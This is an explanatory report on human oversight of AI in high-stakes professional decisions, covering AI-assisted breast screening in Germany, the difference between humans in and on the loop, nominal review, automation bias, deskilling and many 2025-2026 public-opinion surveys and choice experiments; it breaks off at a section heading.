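# Human judgement and human oversight when AI enters high-stakes professional decisions

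## What is professional judgement, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Professional judgement is the decision a trained person makes when rules or scores do not fully settle a particular case, and others can ask that person for their reasons. Doctors exercise it when they diagnose, judges when they sentence and caseworkers when they assess a claim. AI systems now supply scores, recommendations and drafts for many such decisions, and in some settings they make the decision themselves. High-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, income, job or legal position, cause the most concern.

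Breast cancer screening in Germany is a useful first example because researchers have documented in detail which steps the software takes and which the doctor takes. The national programme covers women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms. Staff take four X-ray images (mammograms) of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds the images suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains after that meeting, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 screening sites where radiologists could choose, for each examination, whether to read with software called Vara MG.

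The software tags examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist when its model rates them as highly unsuspicious. It also identifies highly suspicious examinations, but doesn't flag them at first. The radiologist reads the images, and an alert marking the suspect region appears only if the radiologist judges them unsuspicious. The radiologist then has to reconsider and accept or reject the suggestion.

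Vara MG is therefore decision support, meaning a system that gives a score, recommendation or draft to a person who decides. A radiologist overrides the system by departing from its recommendation, for example by rejecting the alert or by referring a scan tagged "normal" to the consensus conference.

### What the radiologist contributes

Part of professional judgement is noticing what matters. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses breast screening as an example of people and software working side by side. The software flags likely abnormalities, while the radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend follow-up tests. If the software works from images alone, somebody has to know that an old operation could explain a shadow. But radiologists sometimes miss things that software picks up, which is why the alerts exist.

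Once the facts are in view, the radiologist has to weigh them, and some have no common scale. Recalling a woman may catch a cancer early, but it may also frighten a healthy woman and lead to invasive procedures she did not need. Philosophers call such things incommensurable. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this from being incomparable, because a person can correctly judge that one option is better than another without being able to measure how much better. A radiologist can therefore be right to recall a woman even if no calculation proves it. Software needs a cut-off, and whoever sets it decides in advance, for every woman, how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. A radiologist has at least some room to reconsider that trade-off for an individual woman.

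Professionals also have to decide how a general guideline applies to a particular patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment*, Kant held that judging essentially involves both following rules and applying them to particular objects. A second rule about how to apply the first doesn't remove the need for judgement, since someone has to apply that rule too. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) discusses the legal version of this idea, which he calls individual justice. It means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. But professionals generalise too. Radiologists learn from thousands of earlier scans, and they would be worse at their work if they didn't. Binns's claim is easier to accept for a judge who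 hears a defendant speak than for a radiologist who may never meet the woman being screened.

Finally, a professional answers for the result. A patient, a court or an employer can ask the radiologist why a scan passed as normal, and the reply has consequences for the radiologist, who may be struck off the medical register. Software may print an explanation next to its output, but it can't be disciplined in this way. Answering for a decision is also different from getting it right, because a doctor can justify a reasonable decision that turned out badly, while someone who guessed correctly may have no reasons to give.

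### Four levels of control and two positions on the loop

Survey researchers have to explain to laypeople, in a sentence or so, how much of a decision the machine makes. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) presented Swiss residents with seven decisions, including setting an insurance premium, making a diagnosis and releasing a prisoner. For each decision, respondents chose which of four levels of control was best. The table paraphrases each option and adds a screening version and the usual engineering term.

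| Level of control | What the option means | In breast screening | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | A person decides and AI plays no part | Radiologists read without the software | No loop |
| Human with AI assistance | A person decides, and AI advises on what the best decision might be | Radiologists read with tags and alerts, then submit the report | Human in the loop |
| AI with human oversight | AI can decide, but a person always checks and intervenes if necessary | The software issues "normal" results, and a radiologist watches and can stop them | Human on the loop |
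| AI only | AI decides independently and automatically | The software issues "normal" results that nobody reviews | Human out of the loop |

Eisemann and colleagues analysed a hypothetical version of the bottom row, in which no radiologist reads the scans that the software tags as normal and the tag becomes the final classification. Any sign of cancer that the software missed on those scans would go undetected at least until the woman's next examination or her first symptoms.

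A human is in the loop when a decision takes effect only after a person has made or approved it, and on the loop when the system decides and a person monitors it and can step in. If that person is absent, the process stops in the first case and continues in the second. Baum and Laux describe this difference as one between a gate and a switch. An approval requirement is a gate because nothing passes without it, while a veto is a switch because the process runs by default and the person can divert it.

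Baum and Laux think that requiring a human's approval differs in kind from giving a human the chance to object, and that older scales of automation hide this. One such scale puts a computer that acts if the human approves just one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. If a busy doctor doesn't respond, the first computer won't act but the second will. On this view, a compulsory sign-off counts as keeping a human in the loop, even if the signature has become routine.

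This test shows that the survey wording is ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues match AI with human oversight to the human on the loop, which is the natural reading. But a person who should "always check" the decision might do so before it takes effect and be able to hold it back until satisfied, which would make the check a gate. Two respondents could therefore choose the same answer with different arrangements in mind. Other researchers divide the scale differently. In the four-level scale of *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), the option one step short of full automation has the AI perform the task and ask the person for suggestions or confirmation "when appropriate", so the person may see only some of the cases. A 2026 survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* contrasts AI that assists, AI that makes the final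 decision without human supervision, and no AI at all. Support for "a human in the loop" may therefore mean different things in different polls.

Some writers add a more distant position, in which a person is "over the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this term for someone who sets the system's objectives and reviews its performance in aggregate. It also describes the strengths and weaknesses of each position. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring is quicker but depends on people staying vigilant. Aggregate review can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux similarly note that someone who reads the logs every week can change how the system treats future cases, but cannot change a decision that has already taken effect.

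### Oversight, and review in name only

Human oversight, in the broad sense, is any arrangement that assigns people to monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system. It covers people in, on and over the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that the supervising person typically has authority to influence the system or its effects. The EU's AI Act makes effective oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

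Baum and Laux define oversight more narrowly. On their account an overseer stands outside the chain that produces the decision, so a radiologist whose report the process needs is, in that role, part of what someone else should oversee. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this division. A tool analyses head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologists and emergency doctors who use it are doing the diagnostic task. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and safety officers who watch for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. Where no second person is available, one doctor has to do both jobs. Baum and Laux accept that this will happen but regard it as a problem to design around, because running a process makes people familiar with it and may deprive them of the distance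 they need to criticise it.

The broad sense is more useful for following public debate, where people use "oversight" and "human in the loop" to cover almost everything. But Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people increasingly use "human in the loop" to suggest a safety that the arrangement may not provide, much as companies use green language to make their products look better. The gate test shows how this can happen. A clerk who must click "approve" before any file takes effect is in the loop by any definition, even if the clerk clicks without reading and so checks nothing.

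Human review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to take it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A reviewer's job title and software do not determine whether the review is nominal. The same radiologist using the same software could provide a real check in a quiet week but only nominal review after the worklist has tripled.

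Even people with time and authority can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is following a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a radiologist passes a scan tagged "normal" despite a visible mass. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that researchers first described this bias in aviation. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice that one would have accepted from a person, or that is known to be better than one's own judgement.

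Neither error shows up in a count of how often doctors agree with the software. A radiologist who never overrides it may have automation bias, or may have had a run of cases in which the software was right. Telling these apart requires knowing the correct answer and what evidence the radiologist had. Most of these arrangements are meant to achieve human-AI synergy, in which the person and system together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding because a radiologist can do better with the software than without it and still do worse than the software alone.

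### What can be lost, and how to tell

When AI takes over part of a professional's work, people may lose the human decision itself, the skill behind it, or a person who answers for it. These losses can occur separately. A screening programme could keep radiologists signing every report while their ability to read a scan unaided faded. Another could automate the "normal" results and keep highly skilled readers for the rest. Someone may object to one of these changes but not the other, and evidence about skill does not show whether patients mind either of them.

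People who want a person to decide about them lose something when a machine decides instead, perhaps even where the machine would do as well. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes an emerging legal claim of this kind and complains that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. Opinion studies ask people to rate an arrangement. Baumann and colleagues, for example, asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make a given decision. The weakness of such questions is that respondents can ask for a human without giving anything up. Choice studies introduce a trade-off. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, showed 9,000 respondents pairs of decision-makers for pre-trial release or bank loans and had them choose one from each pair. The profiles differed in whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm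 and in three measures of performance. With enough such choices, researchers can estimate how much performance people would give up to have a human.

Deskilling is the loss of a professional's ability to do a task unaided after a system has taken over part of it. Opinion is little help in detecting this loss; professionals have to be tested without the system and compared with their own earlier results or with colleagues who never used it. Results with the system switched on cannot show the loss, because the system may be making up for it. Baum and Laux trace the concern to Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of automation, which argued that automating a task often leaves people with harder work and less practice at it. In the hypothetical screening programme, radiologists would see only the scans that the software had not cleared, so they might get worse at recognising ordinary images, or better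 at hard ones.

Testing professionals without AI makes less sense for some work. Baum and Laux describe a surgeon who operates with an augmented-reality display that shows tissue boundaries the surgeon could not otherwise see. Without the display, there is no equivalent judgement to measure. They also describe an intensive-care doctor who has developed a sense of which patients are in danger while relying on an early-warning system. That doctor may do well without the system but still miss the same kinds of cases the system misses.

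Finding out whether a decision has lost the person who answers for it takes something closer to an accident investigation than to a survey or an exam. To learn who could have changed the outcome, the investigator asks who saw the case before the decision took effect, what they knew, how long they had, and whether anyone would have acted on their refusal. Suppose a woman has a cancer that the software tagged as normal. If a radiologist had enough time to read the scan and passed it, the investigator can question that radiologist. If no radiologist read it, the investigator has to turn to the people who chose the cut-off and the managers who let the tag stand as the result. They could have changed the policy, but none of them saw her scan.

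## How worried is the public, and about which decisions?

Most people who answered polls in 2026 would let AI do part of a doctor's work, but very few would let it decide alone. The most detailed figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. For each of eight healthcare tasks, respondents could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to AI doing it "if a human does a final review", or not open to it.

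| Task | AI on its own (%) | AI with a final human review (%) | No AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for patients | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Appointment scheduling | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Repeat prescription orders | 17 | 53 | 21 |
| Note-taking in appointments | 13 | 56 | 23 |
| Analysis of scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Explanation of test results | 8 | 53 | 31 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |
| Insurance claim decisions | 5 | 38 | 46 |

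Final review was the most common answer for every task except insurance claims, where more people wanted no AI at all. Pew didn't ask for reasons, but one possible explanation is that an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so people may suspect that it would choose software that refuses more of them. They have less reason to suspect this kind of motive in medicine, where patients can usually assume that a doctor wants the right diagnosis.

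Respondents were also more open to AI reading a scan than making a diagnosis, with 26% ruling it out for scans and 41% for diagnosis. Many seem to regard the scan as evidence and the diagnosis as the decision. In breast screening the two are hard to separate, because a radiologist who sees nothing suspicious in the images has largely decided that the woman needs no further tests.

Respondents were less accepting of AI when asked about their own doctor. Half were open to AI making a diagnosis, nearly all of them only if a human reviewed it. But only 30% were comfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 60% were uncomfortable. The wording may explain the difference, since being "open to" something commits a person to less than being comfortable with it, and the second question also covered treatments. Otherwise the lower figure would be surprising,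 because a doctor who uses AI keeps more of the decision than one who reviews a diagnosis AI has already made.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 46% of respondents were not sure whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care. When providers do use it, 72% thought it extremely or very important that they tell patients, and 63% wanted more say over whether providers use it in their care.

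### Courts, jobs and public services

Resistance looks at least as strong outside medicine. The Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026 about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in these decisions. About a third (34%) would let AI assist with hiring, and 26% with parole. The sample came from an online company that filled quotas instead of selecting people at random, so small differences between decisions may not reflect real differences in public opinion.

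Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March, found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,500 adults in the same month, found that people were comfortable with AI for proofreading and online searches but much less so for medical diagnoses, taxes and personal finances.

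The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University survey in which more than 73% of 2,122 US adults wanted the law to guarantee them contact with a human in healthcare, the courts, education and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and included people with the most positive views of AI. But a right to interact with a person is weaker than a right to have a person decide. A benefits office could satisfy the weaker right by having an employee explain a machine's decision that the employee had no power to change.

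### When the doctor is tired or the software disagrees

The UK public is almost evenly divided over using AI in clinical decisions, even when the doctor stays in charge. For King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), the research company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults online between 24 and 30 March 2026. It asked whether they supported or opposed the NHS using AI "to help doctors and other healthcare professionals with clinical decisions". It found that 37% supported this, 38% opposed it and 23% neither supported nor opposed it. More people were strongly opposed (15%) than strongly in favour (8%).

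Respondents then said what should happen if an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with their doctor about a diagnosis. A majority (55%) wanted a second doctor to review the diagnosis before anyone made a decision. Another 26% wanted their own doctor to have the final say, and 9% wanted to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves. Only 7% would follow the AI, even though that option specified that evidence showed it was more accurate than doctors in this type of case.

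Quinnipiac University got a similar result when it asked Americans what they would rely on if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Of those asked, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% the human alone and 3% the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes this to a lack of trust in AI. But someone who trusts the AI a great deal could still choose the combination, assuming that two readers catch more than one. The question didn't mention that a hospital would have to find time for a person to read the scans, or that the person might overrule the AI when it was right.

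Whether people trust a doctor more than an AI system depends partly on how the doctor is described. King's College London asked part of its sample whether they would trust an AI system or "a doctor" more to get the right outcome, and asked the rest about a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift". The share who trusted the doctor more fell from 58% in the first version to 45% in the second for predicting which patients were most at risk of a stroke, from 51% to 40% for detecting skin cancer from photographs, and from 65% to 50% for deciding who gets treated first in an emergency department. The drop was largest for psychological therapy, from 78% to 55%, even though that was the task for which people trusted "a doctor" most.

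Few of those respondents came to trust AI more than the doctor. For therapy, the share who trusted AI more rose only from 5% to 12%, and most of the others who had lost confidence in the doctor trusted both about equally. Still, the comparison suggests that when a pollster offers "a human" as the alternative to AI, many respondents imagine someone rested and attentive.

People in Britain also overestimate how many GPs use AI. Their median guess was that 39% of GPs use AI tools in clinical decision-making, but a 2025 survey of GPs by the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners found that 8% did. For any use in clinical practice, including notes and administration, the median guess was 43%, compared with 28% in the survey. Some respondents who opposed clinical AI may therefore have believed that their own surgery already used it.

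Among the 8% of respondents who said a professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% had felt comfortable, while 24% of the other respondents expected to feel comfortable. But the first group was only 171 people, and a doctor may be more likely to use a chatbot openly with a patient who seems receptive.

### What people expect to lose

Many people expect AI to reduce personal contact more than accuracy. In the Pew Research Center survey, slightly more people thought AI would make diagnoses more accurate (29%) than less accurate (24%). But 47% expected the relationship between patient and doctor to get worse, and only 10% expected it to get better. Even more people (51%) expected the security of health records to get worse, and only 8% expected it to get better.

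King's College London found much the same when it asked about the next ten years. More people expected the quality of healthcare for people like them to improve (42%) than to decline (25%), yet 49% expected their personal relationship with healthcare providers to suffer. When asked which feeling was closest to their own about the NHS using AI for clinical tasks, 39% chose anxiety about whether it is safe and accurate, and 24% chose concern that healthcare will feel less human. Better software might reassure the anxious group, but it could do little for people who mainly want to deal with a person.

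Another fear is cognitive dependency, meaning that reliance on AI leaves people unable to think for themselves. Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, commissioned the pollster YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, and cognitive dependency came next at 56%. Anthropic counted everyone from the second point of a five-point scale upwards as worried, so the 56% includes people who were only somewhat worried.

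Anthropic describes the fear of becoming dependent on AI as mostly anticipatory. Only about a fifth of people who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Worry was also less common among people who used AI every day at work (46%) than among those who never used it at work (62%).

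The disruption question is a weak test, though, because it measures how much people rely on AI, not whether they can still manage without it. Some people may also rely on it less because they fear dependency. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. Independent polls confirm that the fear is widespread. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about half of 5,023 adults expected AI to erode creative thinking. Elon University's *Poll* (2025), with 1,005 adults, found the public considerably more negative than experts about AI's effect on decision-making and problem-solving. All these questions concern people in general, so the answers are not evidence that doctors or judges are losing their skills.

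### Sex, income and country

Women are warier than men about AI in medicine. In the Pew Research Center survey, 42% of women thought using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments would lead to worse health for patients, and 31% expected better health. Among men, 30% expected worse health and 44% expected better. In Britain, 46% of women and 30% of men opposed clinical use.

Income makes an even larger difference in the American figures. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected better health outcomes, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. The gap extends to routine tasks such as ordering prescription refills, which 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI doing in some form, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Perhaps richer patients expect AI to add to a doctor's attention, while poorer patients expect it to replace that attention. Pew did not test that idea, and education,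 which tends to go with income, shows a similar pattern.

Views also differ by race, at least on some decisions. Pew found that 65% of Asian adults would accept some role for AI in deciding insurance claims, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults.

Baumann and colleagues found divisions in Switzerland similar to those in the US and Britain. They surveyed 1,514 residents in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, weighting both samples to match the population. In both years, respondents found AI least acceptable for releasing a prisoner, stopping a patient's therapy and choosing whom to interview for a job. They were much more willing to let it detect fake news or set an insurance premium. Only about 3% accepted AI stopping therapy without human oversight.

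Opposition to AI decisions grew between the two Swiss surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Averaged over all seven decisions, the share who wanted only a human to decide rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Two-thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and AI. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. French speakers were less accepting than German speakers, and the gap widened for medical decisions.

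Differences this large within one small country are a reason not to assume that American percentages apply elsewhere. The two surveys don't establish that ChatGPT caused the change, since news coverage and parliamentary debate about AI also grew rapidly in that period. The researchers gave respondents the same definition of AI both times, which included voice assistants and self-driving cars as examples, but by 2023 many people may have been thinking of a chatbot anyway.

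### Why young adults have become more wary

Pew asked US adults about AI's effect on patients' health in 2022 and again in 2026. The overall result barely changed, because younger adults became more pessimistic while older adults became more hopeful.

| Age | Better health, 2022 (%) | Better health, 2026 (%) | Worse health, 2022 (%) | Worse health, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 44 | 31 | 29 | 45 |
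| 30–49 | 39 | 35 | 32 | 39 |
| 50–64 | 33 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
| 65 and over | 34 | 42 | 33 | 26 |

Other polls have found a general decline in support for AI. A January survey of 1,007 adults, commissioned by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), found that 42% were open to AI as part of their own care, down from 52% in 2024. Ravi Tripathi, the center's chief health informatics officer, compares the fall to the usual hype cycle of a new technology and expects support to recover within two to five years.

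Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47%. Disappointment with what AI can do may not explain the increase, since the share of Americans who think AI gives worse medical advice than people fell by five percentage points between 2023 and 2026.

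Worry about work probably explains part of the shift among the young. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The share of under-30s who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. Most people over 65 also expect job losses, but few still have a career to protect. Young adults who associate AI with a shrinking job market may be less willing to accept it in a hospital.

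Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has also fallen. Gallup found that 20% of adults under 30 had at least some trust, down from 30% a year earlier, and 41% had none at all.

Unfamiliarity with AI is a poor explanation for public worry about it. In a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 47% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of over-65s, even though fewer of the under-30s had not used AI in the past month (15% compared with 34%). Overall, however, frequent users were less likely to expect harm (29%) than people who had not used AI in the past month (54%).

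King's College London found that a quarter of 18- to 24-year-olds who had used chatbots for health advice thought it had been bad for their mental health. That was the highest share of any age group, although more of these young users thought it had been good for their mental health.

Young adults' objections may also extend well beyond medicine. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of under-30s expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of over-65s. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) also found 18- to 24-year-olds more likely than others to see AI as a risk. Some of the change in Pew's figures reflects turnover within the age group. The youngest respondents in 2026 were 14 in 2022, too young for the earlier survey, and may never have shared the optimism it recorded.

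The generation gap depends on the question, however. CBS News found only slight differences by age in how comfortable people were with AI doing particular tasks, including medical diagnosis. In the King's survey in Britain, 18- to 24-year-olds were the age group most opposed to clinical AI, at 49%, compared with 36% of people over 65. But only 21% of the younger group said that a professional must always review AI decisions about their care, compared with 47% of the over-65s. Young people may doubt that AI should be used in medical care without believing that a doctor's review would fix the problem. The survey had only 222 respondents aged 18 to 24, so the exact percentages for this group are uncertain.

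### What the answers leave open

Polls, unlike choice experiments, let people ask for a human without giving anything up in return, and respondents' own behaviour suggests that they sometimes put convenience first. In the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center survey, 51% said they had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. In Britain, 15% of adults had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and a quarter of those who used AI for health purposes gave long waits as a reason.

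People can consult a chatbot at home and still worry about their hospital using AI without being hypocritical. They can ignore the chatbot's answer, but they may not know that the hospital uses AI and may have no way to refuse it.

Small changes in wording also produce very different levels of support. When a King's College London survey asked who should prevail in a disagreement, only 7% would follow an AI with better evidence behind it. A later question asked when people would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional reviewing them. This time 23% ticked "once AI has been proven more accurate than healthcare professionals", and only 36% insisted on human review in every case. The disagreement question allowed one answer and offered a second doctor as an alternative, while the later question allowed several answers, so neither percentage is the true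 level of support for automated decisions.

The phrase "a human does a final review" is even vaguer. Some of the 47% who chose it for diagnosis may have pictured a doctor who examines the patient and reaches a conclusion before looking at the software's answer, while others may have pictured a doctor who reads a finished report and signs it. Pew's question did not rule out a nominal review, and no opinion poll can establish whether a review catches errors.

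People still expect a lot of the professional. When King's College London asked people who they would hold most responsible if a problem in a scan or X-ray went unnoticed after a professional had used AI to look for it, 34% named the doctor or other professional, 24% the hospital or NHS trust and 6% the company that developed the software.

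## How much do people value a human when they have to choose?

Choice experiments, unlike polls, can show what people would give up to have a human involved. The usual design is the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's separate effect on the choice.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, with 3,000 US adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. They were told that a booth at a nearby medical facility would photograph the rash and an AI system would give an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of possible visits and chose one visit from each. All the visits used AI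 and cost the same.

The visits differed in six features: how well the AI performed compared with doctors, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI was trained on, whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it, whether the Mayo Clinic had certified it, and whether the local hospital had certified it. For each feature, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect, which is how much the chance of people choosing a visit changes, on average, when that feature changes and the other five vary at random.

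| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a GP | AI worse than a GP | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
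| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

An effect of 18.4 points means that people chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41% of the time. But in roughly half of the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so a clinician's presence could not affect the choice. When only one visit had a clinician, people must have chosen it about 68% of the time. They chose the other visit nearly a third of the time, presumably often because it offered something else they wanted.

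### Would people give up the clinician for a better machine?

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. This is true across the whole range they offered, which started with an AI system worse than a GP, but most of the gain came from raising the system to a GP's standard. Going from there to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. A hospital whose software already matches a GP might therefore attract more patients by putting a clinician in the room than by buying the best system available.

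The experiment doesn't show how many percentage points of accuracy people would give up to have a clinician, because respondents saw descriptions such as "better than a specialist" instead of error rates. The effects are also averages. A clinician may matter less when the AI is excellent, and an average of 18.4 points could reflect a mild preference shared by most people or a strong one held by a minority.

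Respondents also could not choose a visit without AI. They were told only that the clinician would be "present during the visit", not whether that person would check the diagnosis or could change it. Bracic and colleagues treat the clinician's presence as a stand-in for a human in the loop, but some respondents may just have wanted someone to talk to. The trust ratings give some support to this reading. GP-level performance and a clinician's presence had almost the same effect on choice, but GP-level performance did more to raise trust in the diagnosis.

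An earlier conjoint experiment produced a different ranking. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) had people choose among healthcare providers that were human or automated, were 81%, 84% or 87% accurate, and charged $20, $40 or $60. Whether the provider was human influenced choices most, with accuracy a close second and price well behind. The range of options probably explains much of the difference from the rash study, because people have less reason to give up a human when they can gain at most six percentage points of accuracy.

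Researchers have also disagreed about what the rest of the 2019 evidence shows. In three of the studies, participants compared a human provider with another human or a computer that was equally accurate, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that participants preferred the computer when it was more accurate. For skin cancer screening, their average rating was 4.64 when the computer was slightly better and 5.97 when it was much better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Their preference for a better computer was weaker than their preference for a better human.

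Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. By "compensatory" they mean that strengths can make up for weaknesses, so a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh the lack of a human. In a rejoinder, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) warned that other researchers may cite this kind of work as evidence that people refuse AI outright.

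In Germany, accuracy again mattered more than whether doctors took part in the decision. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, gave 3,030 people descriptions of a hospital that used AI and asked them to rate their support for it on a seven-point scale. For diagnosis, support was 0.41 points lower when the AI decided independently than when it worked with doctors. Compared with an AI that was wrong as often as doctors, support was 0.78 points lower for one that was wrong more often and 0.70 points higher for one that was wrong less often.

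The largest drop, 0.86 points, came when doctors could not trace how the AI reached its decisions and nobody monitored it. Kühne and colleagues classify this as a lack of transparency. But monitoring is also a form of human oversight, so the smaller figure for independent decisions probably understates how much people cared about human involvement. Kühne and colleagues also describe a Danish conjoint experiment in which the most important feature of a hospital was whether doctors kept ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment planning.

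People may be more willing to accept lower quality in order to have a human when the conversation itself is part of the care. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 patients in Berlin who were about to have a hip replaced. They chose between a doctor who gave poorer information about the operation and an AI system that gave much better information without a doctor. On average they preferred the doctor, but only slightly to moderately. The patients were considering their own upcoming operation, but each group had 12 patients and was filled in order of enrolment, so the study provides little evidence of how common this preference is.

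### Why people want a human

Patients often worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them, a concern Longoni and colleagues call uniqueness neglect. They found that people who saw themselves as more unusual were more resistant to medical AI. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. A manager who buys software for other people's care may therefore not feel the objection that patients will have.

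People also object to machines making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this aversion, covering driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants objected partly because they thought that machines could neither fully think nor feel. They objected even when the outcome was good, so better accuracy can't fully answer the objection. Limiting the machine to giving advice made it more acceptable, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

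People also trust algorithms less with tasks that seem to be matters of taste or feeling. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that trust rose when they described the same task as more objective. Medical decisions can also seem subjective or objective depending on how they are described. Matching a photograph of a rash to one of three conditions sounds more like measurement than deciding whether an operation is worth the risk.

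People also seem to value human judges in court partly because they expect better judgments from them. In two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. Doubts about the accuracy of the outcome and the AI judge's thoroughness explained more of the gap than any belief that the parties had lost the chance to speak. These ratings can't settle whether a defendant has a moral claim to a human hearing.

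Bansak and Paulson found something similar in their experiment on pre-trial release and bank loans. When the stated performance was equal, respondents tended to prefer human decision-makers, but this preference came from a subset who expected humans to do better in the real world. Another group expected algorithms to do better and preferred them. People who are told that two decision-makers are equally accurate may not believe it, so some of the apparent preference for humans may be an expectation that algorithms will do worse.

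### When people turn against an algorithm, and when they prefer it

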